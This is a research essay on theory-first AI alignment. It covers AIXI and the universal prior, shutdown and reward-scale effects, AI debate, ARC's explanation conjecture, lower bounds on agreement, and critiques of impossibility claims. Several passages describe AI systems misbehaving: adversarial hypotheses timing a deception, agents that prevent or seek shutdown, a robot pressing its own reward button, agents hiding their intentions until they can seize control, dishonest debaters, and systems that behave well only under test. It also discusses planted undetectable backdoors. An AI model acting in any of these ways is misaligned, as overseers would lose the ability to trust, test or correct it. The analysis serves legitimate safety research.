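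They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions people might never take. In theory, staying close to this imitator avoids the problem. But the imitator is also intractable, and they say researchers don't yet have the tools to test it.

### Adversarial hypotheses in the universal prior

The universal prior contains programs that simulate other agents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that some of these agents could gain influence over its predictions. The argument goes roughly as follows:

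1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings might realise that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe's output counts as a prediction.
3. They could make this output match the data that those people see until a critical moment, then change it to influence a decision.
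4. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it to find the data. The beings can concentrate on data that matter for decisions, so their program might single out the right data in fewer bits.

The argument depends most on its last step. Suppose the honest program needs 700 bits, with 400 for the laws of physics and 300 to locate the data. An adversarial program might need 650 bits, with 400 for its universe, 50 for an output channel and 200 for the beings' choice of target. It would then have 2⁵⁰ times as much weight as the honest program. But if the beings had to divide their output among 2³⁰⁰ possible targets, their program would effectively need 750 bits, and the honest program would outweigh it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they depend on the reference machine.

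An adversarial program loses its influence once the data contradict it, but one error at the wrong time might already have done serious damage. If an honest 700-bit program generates a deterministic sequence, the error bound for the universal prior limits the total number of errors to 700, but it doesn't limit the damage from each one. An agent may also avoid the observations that would correct its errors. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* describes how a malign hypothesis with too much weight could give AIXI a lasting false belief about where its rewards come from.

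Others object that the argument relies on too much speculation about what the simulated beings want and can work out. These beings would have to care about universes they can't otherwise reach, and predict our data as well as the honest program does. The universal prior ignores running time, so the amount of computation this takes matters only when the prior is approximated.

A prior that penalises time should weaken this particular threat. If a program's weight is divided by its running time, a program that takes 10⁶⁰ steps loses about 100 bits relative to one that takes 10³⁰. This greatly reduces the weight of programs that simulate a universe until intelligent beings evolve. It also reduces the weight of a faithful simulation of our universe, so faster shortcuts gain relative weight. Some of those shortcuts might be compact programs that plan towards a goal, and the penalty does not guarantee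 that their goals are harmless.

Penalising memory has a less predictable effect, because a program can reuse the same memory during a very long computation. BoMAI's prior penalises only the memory used during an episode, so simulated beings could plan between episodes with unlimited memory and carry only short instructions into the next one. If its assumptions hold, BoMAI's theorem still implies that the agent eventually settles on benign models, but it doesn't rule out a well-timed deception before then.

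### How well each result carries over

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* predicts that statements about AIXI will hold at best asymptotically for real systems, so it recommends guarantees that hold despite large constant factors. By that standard, the best results depend on a feature that a computable program can reproduce exactly. The table lists results roughly from most to least transferable.

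| Result | What the proof relies on | What an approximation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Off-policy learning and endless exploration | The full result for Q-learning with a table, but not for neural networks in general |
| Compensation for new goals | Exact values within the agent's model | Protection while errors are smaller than the price of manipulation |
| Pessimistic agent | A hypothesis in which rewards stop after the event | Protection if the list of hypotheses errs by being too long |
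| Bayesian bound on harm | The true theory on the list | A looser bound if the theory stays on the list, none if it doesn't |
| Off switch in assistance games | Correct beliefs and remaining uncertainty | Protection against small planning errors, but not against a wrong model |
| BoMAI | An exact search over models and a memory assumption | The short horizon and the sealed room, without the theorem |
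| Staying close to human behaviour | The exact human policy | No reliable protection, even with an ideal Bayesian imitator |

### Death and the range of rewards

Some behaviour of universal agents depends on a detail that disappears in a computable version. Like the universal prior, AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it assigns at each step can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever.

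This makes the choice of reward scale important. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward, they range from −1 to 0 and death becomes the best outcome. An agent that could earn 0.8 per step by staying alive now expects −0.2 per step, while death is still worth 0. When probabilities add up to 1, such a shift doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues prove that a variant of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards range from 0 to 1 and seeks it when they range from −1 to 0.

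AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can only learn while it is alive. If every step carries a 10% risk of death and the agent survives 50 steps, its odds for the hypothesis of no risk against the true hypothesis grow by a factor of about 194. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

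They suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They also warn that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

The interpretation of missing probability as death is disputed. *AIXI with general utility functions* considers it insufficiently justified, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* offers an alternative that treats the missing probability as the predictor's ignorance. Under this alternative, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, and the agent assumes the worst one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so the agent behaves as it does under the death interpretation. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives −1 forever, so the agent is no longer attracted to death.

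A computable predictor whose probabilities always add up to 1 has no missing probability to interpret, so its designer has to choose a value for being switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that if that value is 0, the agent can gain by preventing shutdown or by seeking it, unless its expected future reward is exactly 0. An ordinary program can therefore show the same reversal when someone shifts its rewards.

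## What intractability implies for theory-first alignment

Theory-first alignment starts from ideal agents and rules, but its theorems often guarantee less when a real program replaces the ideal. In response, some researchers want to solve alignment for unlimited computers first and deal with computational limits later. Others want the theorems to account for those limits from the start. A few argue that intractability rules out safety guarantees altogether.

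### Starting with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the first approach the methodology of unbounded analysis. On this view, anyone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is still confused about what the problem is. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a machine follows necessarily from the last and a player's moves do not. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, so he could not even have started on the problem. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

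*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, uses the same example. Soares and Fallenstein accept that engineers often build things first and explain them later, but they think this is too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic. To trust a system, they want to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular program can be expected to solve it. Researchers can study the first question now, but they can't answer the second until they have the program.

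They also argue that stating the problem exactly makes it safer to delegate the rest of the work. Someone who understands Bayesian inference can ask an AI system for better approximations to it, while someone who has never heard of probability can only ask for good ways to revise their confidence and can't easily check the answer. This argument has become more practical since 2014, because AI models can now find proofs as difficult as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but someone still has to decide which theorem would make a system safe.

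*MIRI's Approach* selects problems that would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. One such problem is how an agent can decide to build a successor that shares its goals. The agent could simulate the successor exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be smaller than the one before. The assumption of unlimited computation has removed the real difficulty, which is how to trust a mind that one can't fully predict. *Unbounded analysis* recommends addressing this by requiring the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

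A second pitfall is to name the difficulty without solving it. AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist could add a term for "the value of all effects on the agent itself", but this makes no progress on the problem unless the theorist also says how to calculate the term.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda and promised a breakthrough in its older one. The breakthrough was logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and guarantees that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm is computable but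 far too slow to use. Even so, the method's definition of good reasoning already refers to what bounded reasoners can do.

AIXI Labs gave a newer argument for starting with an ideal when it announced its research programme in July 2026. Provably efficient learning algorithms usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. The lab thinks this leaves out the central problem of how an agent should learn when some mistakes are permanent, such as disabling the people who correct it. It would study efficient algorithms for such environments if any existed, but it considers worst-case tractability too strict a requirement. AI has always relied on heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, and a theory that allowed only provably efficient algorithms would exclude deep learning.

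The lab therefore plans to prove results about variants of AIXI, use language models to build counterparts of the safest ones, and test whether these counterparts behave as predicted. Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs suggests some counterparts in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Training only on short-term feedback might imitate an agent with a short horizon, and software that detects unfamiliar situations might imitate a pessimistic agent.

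Wyeth concedes that theorems about AIXI hold for real systems at best asymptotically. They therefore guarantee nothing about any particular system, and most of the evidence has to come from tests. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained over long horizons become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but it is unsure how this happens or how close the resemblance becomes. Critics reply that a powerful system might combine many specialised methods that have little in common with AIXI.

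A problem that nobody can solve with unlimited computation may also be easier with less, because more computation can strengthen the threat as well as the solution. For example, a penalty on slow programs weakens the hostile programs that might influence the universal prior. A researcher who insists on solving the unbounded problem first may spend years on a danger that no real system faces.

### Putting the limits inside the theorem

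Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also aims for a mathematical theory of agents, but one that applies to agents that could exist. Its typical result is a regret bound. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns while learning than the best policy for its environment would earn. A useful bound shows that regret stays small with a realistic amount of data and computation.

One obstacle is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can't satisfy it, because the world is too large for the agent to model exactly and also contains the agent. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over the set. For example, a hypothesis might be the set of all distributions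 in which every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. An agent can learn to rely on the even-numbered bits without having a correct model of the others.

Irreversible mistakes are another obstacle. An agent that has to try everything to learn will eventually try something fatal, so no bound on its regret can hold for all environments. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor act in its place. If the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake and sometimes takes the best action, the agent can learn to act well without making such mistakes itself. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a mentor in a similar way.

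The agenda's main weakness so far is that its guarantees are strongest in the simplest environments, such as bandits and small Markov decision processes. For richer environments, many of the bounds limit the amount of data an agent needs but not its computing time. AIXI Labs would predict this, since it doubts that anyone can build a theory of AI safety directly on efficient algorithms.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from trained neural networks and wants to use an explanation of a network's structure to estimate how often the network would do something terrible. Testing alone is a poor way to estimate this, because if a network fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests will find no failure 99.9% of the time.

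In 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman published a precise conjecture about when explanations should exist. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble 3n bits in a way that can be undone. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of them would also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. So if a circuit is special, there should be a reason. The conjecture is that a fast program exists that accepts some short explanation for every special circuit, but no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

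The 99% figure allows the program a few mistakes, which may make ARC's goal achievable despite computational limits. If the program never accepted an explanation for a circuit that wasn't special, every special circuit would have a short proof that it was special. Recognising special circuits is coNP-complete, so NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation might exist that nobody can find. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network during training, so that finding it takes about as much computation as training the network. This is the most doubtful step, because training can produce a working network without any record of why it works. ARC has mostly tested its methods on very small networks.

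### Debate with bounded debaters

In AI debate, researchers added computational limits to a theorem that lacked them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could recognise the better argument even when the question was too hard for the judge to answer alone.

A short debate can settle a dispute about a very long computation. Suppose one debater claims that a program will print "yes" after 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. That debater must state what the program's memory will contain at the halfway point. The opponent chooses the half they think contains a mistake, and the first debater then describes the midpoint of that half. After 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the original claim was false, at least one half contains a mistake in every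 round, so an opponent who always picks a half with a mistake wins.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. A single adviser who supplies proofs for the judge to check can help only with problems in NP. But the debaters must still do the hard computation. In the example, an honest debater has to know what the memory contains after half a trillion steps, and for PSPACE problems in general the number of steps can be exponential.

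In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how debate can fail when the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that the number is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor, but can't tell which half to challenge. Choosing correctly about a thousand times in a row would reveal the factor, and no known method can factor such numbers in a reasonable time.

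Here the judge could run the fast test. A debate about whether a complicated plan is safe may have no such test, and the judge then sees a plausible but mistaken argument that nobody can refute. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the mistake is either, so the strategy takes little computation.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved theorems in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step. For an argument with a million steps, an honest opponent can find a mistake by checking every step, while the judge checks only one. The theorems also cover steps that depend on human judgements with some randomness, as long as small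 changes in those judgements don't change the result much.

This version needs an argument that someone can write out in full. It doesn't help when an AI system has good reason to believe an answer, perhaps from seeing millions of similar cases, but can't break that reason into steps a person could check. It therefore covers far fewer problems than the PSPACE theorem.

The same three researchers published another protocol in 2025 for arguments that are too long to write out. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can answer this obfuscated argument by giving every step a probability of 99.9%, without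 having to find the false one. The prover cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong, but together they undermine the conclusion, because 1,000 independent steps with this probability would all be true only about 37% of the time.

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, giving each one a probability of 99.9% is an error of only 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to expose. The theorem therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A conclusion that needs any 900 of 1,000 independent pieces of evidence is stable, but one that depends on a long chain of deductions usually isn't.

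| Version | Computation the honest side may need | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Exponential | Both sides play optimally |
| 2023 | Polynomial | Someone can write out the whole argument |
| 2025 | Comparable to the opponent's | The argument is stable |

Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments that meet these restrictions. The theorems also treat the judge's answers about small steps as the standard of truth, so if the judge is consistently biased, the result can be too. The theorems show which strategies win but don't show that a network will learn them. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* notes that debate assumes fully optimised debaters and does not focus on what happens when training generalises badly.

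### Lower bounds on agreement

Nayebi (2025) asks how hard alignment would be even for perfectly rational agents. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages about each objective. They finish when, with probability greater than 1 − δ, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε for every objective.

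In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves that N agents trying to agree on M objectives to within ε must, in the worst case, exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, whatever method they use. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. But with 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives only about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, if the constant factor is 1. The number of bits grows exponentially only if the number of objectives or agents does. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state of the world, but the theorem doesn't show that human values have this structure.

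Other results depend directly on the number of states, which can be huge.

| Result | Where it applies | Growth with the number of states D |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | Every method | None |
| Stronger lower bound | Methods that first establish shared beliefs, with a limited effect per bit | Proportional to D |
| Sampling lower bound | One family of sampling methods, with a specially chosen rare state | Exponential |
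| Upper bound for bounded agents | The method in the paper | Exponential |

Only the third row shows that exponential time is necessary, and only for one family of methods. In the proof, the agents can learn about each other's beliefs only by sampling, and their beliefs differ by as little as e^(−D). Detecting that difference takes about e^D samples, or 2.7 × 10⁴³ if D is 100. However, such a small difference barely changes the average of an objective that ranges from 0 to 1. Two agents with no private information would already agree to within any practical ε before sampling. The result matters more if designers also care about rare catastrophes that barely affect the average.

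For two agents with one objective, the same starting beliefs and very loose tolerances, the formula in the last row gives an upper bound on the number of steps that has about 19 trillion digits. The proof guarantees nothing faster, though actual agreement could be faster.

All of these lower bounds are worst-case results, because they state that some difficult objectives and beliefs exist. They count messages and samples, not computing steps, so they would hold even if ETH were false or P = NP.

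In a discussion of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, one reader points out that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits. If people's values can be inferred from that text, developers may only have to point the model to them. Nayebi correctly replies that the bound applies wherever the information comes from. But the bound counts bits without considering how hard each one is to obtain, and bits that come with the training text are much easier to obtain than answers from human experts.

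Nayebi's published paper calls alignment "tractable in principle" if designers choose few objectives and concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. A follow-up proposes a corrigible agent with five objectives (M = 5) in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and pursuing its task.

Under a strict order of objectives, an agent that plans ahead would sacrifice its whole task for a one-in-a-billion improvement in a higher objective, so in practice it might never get to the task. Nayebi's solution is to define the first four objectives by what the agent does in the next step, ignoring later consequences. A commenter accepts that this works in theory and thinks the remaining challenge is training a real AI system to be that short-sighted about those objectives.

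The follow-up also proves that no program can verify, for every possible agent, whether it will stay safe forever, because such a program could solve the halting problem. But a randomised program can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a polynomial number of steps. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* therefore recommends repeated checks over short periods.

### The claim that alignment is impossible

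*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and argues that it is logically impossible to make AI safe through machine learning. It starts from what it calls the enumeration paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour, but training a system to be safe would require examples that cover all those rules. The argument assumes that a system can't learn a rule from an incomplete set of examples. Programs that read handwriting are again a counterexample, although their success on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee success on unusual ones.

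The paper's main complexity result is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that behaves safely on an m-bit input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

The proof is sound for perfect safety, but Yao also applies it to a more practical target, an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹. For a system with m input bits, the proof covers only permitted error rates below 2^(−m), the rate that results from a single bad input. A target of 10⁻⁹ is below that threshold only if m is at most 29, and an ordinary computer can check all of the roughly 537 million inputs such a system can have. The paper claims that more complex systems fall further into the intractable region, but its formula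 implies the opposite.

A tester who sees no failures in three billion random inputs can be 95% confident that the error rate on such inputs is below 10⁻⁹. Yao replies that a capable system with the wrong goal will look for unusual situations, and may behave well only while people are testing it. In that case, random tests provide little evidence of how it will act after deployment. This is a strong reason to want worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The coNP result concerns arbitrary policies, and developers can choose a policy whose safety is easier to prove.

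Another theorem states that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen network has no chance of being safe. But in the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold. The proof fails because it does not account for a consequence of its assumption that safety margins are continuous. If a policy exceeds the required margin, all sufficiently similar policies do too, so the safe policies fill a region with positive volume.

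The paper does not assume ETH either. One theorem assumes that certain cryptographic functions take exponential time to break, which is a related but different claim. Refuting ETH would rule this out for functions whose circuits grow only in proportion to key length, but not for all of them. The theorem's more basic problem is that the dangerous behaviour hidden behind such a function occurs on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts.

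A better version would show the behaviour only on a single secret input. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a malicious developer could plant such backdoors in some machine-learning models, and proved that testing can't reveal them under standard cryptographic assumptions. This seriously limits our ability to certify a model from an untrusted source. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, or that a developer who controls the training can't avoid them.

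### Whether AIXI models the right problem

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI would be open to the objection that it maximises a reward its definition takes as given. In practice, people use rewards to communicate what they want, and an agent can receive the reward without doing what they meant.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 when a person presses a button to show that a room is clean. The person sometimes forgets, so cleaning earns 0.8 per step on average. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it would also be rewarded for pressing the button itself. With 100 steps left, trying this once loses 0.3 on average. But if it works, the robot gains 0.2 in each of the other 99 steps, so with a 50% chance of success the expected gain over those steps is 9.9. An agent like AIXI presses the button. An assistant that understood the reward as a message from the person would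 see that its own press gives it no information about whether the room is clean.

Soares and Fallenstein made a similar point in 2014 about the Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI maximises. They expect high-scoring agents to find ways to seize control of their observations. Punishing such attempts would only teach an agent to hide its intentions until it could succeed.

Critics of AIXI Labs argue that this result is better evidence about the model than about advanced AI. A mathematical agent that ignores what a reward is for can be expected to ignore what people want. Developers settled on pretraining followed by short, separate tasks partly because this combination conveys their intentions fairly well, and they will move to longer tasks only if they can still convey those intentions. On this view, alignment theorists should start from assistance games, where the agent has to work out what a person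 wants, and study which solutions to that problem become dangerous as they improve.

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* predicts that developers will train agents on longer tasks and let them keep learning after deployment. The agents would then receive rewards for as long as they run, as AIXI does, and would have a similar incentive to control those rewards. The two sides disagree about whether longer training makes agents pay more attention to the reward itself or to what it is meant to convey, and this will therefore become easier to observe.

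A related objection is that AIXI's goal is fixed by definition, while a trained network may end up with a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. Wyeth replies that a network that can apply its skills in new situations should also keep pursuing reward in them, since a change of circumstances that altered its goal would be expected to damage its abilities too. But an agent with false beliefs keeps making mistakes it can learn from, while an agent with a slightly wrong goal may succeed at everything it attempts.

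By the standards of *Unbounded analysis*, this is the most serious objection to AIXI. The method lets a theorist ignore computation to isolate the confusing part of a problem. If that part of alignment is how people can convey what they want, a model that takes the reward as given leaves it out.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of the first two approaches accept the same hardness theorems but disagree about whether the limits of computation can be dealt with later. The answer differs between chess and debate. A chess program that searches less deeply plays worse, but it is still trying to win, and its opponent has similar limits. In debate, the limits changed which side could win, because a dishonest debater could exploit what the honest one was unable to compute. A solution that assumes unlimited computation is therefore riskier when a person or program can exploit the errors in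 its approximation. A weather forecaster has no such opponent, but a guardrail does if the agent it checks is searching for its mistakes.

The dispute with the third position is mostly about what a guarantee has to cover. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet programmers write loops that obviously end. Similarly, developers don't need a method that certifies every possible AI system if they can build a system that they know how to certify. It is unclear whether such a system could compete with systems trained without regard to proof. AIXI Labs suspects that building one would require replacing deep learning, whereas ARC hopes to keep deep learning and produce an explanation of the network along with the network itself.

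An efficient algorithm proven safe in complex environments where mistakes can be permanent would be strong evidence for the second position. So would an explanation of a large trained network that predicted the network's rare failures. AIXI Labs instead needs evidence that its predictions hold for language-model agents and become more accurate as those agents become more capable, because an asymptotic theorem implies nothing more specific.
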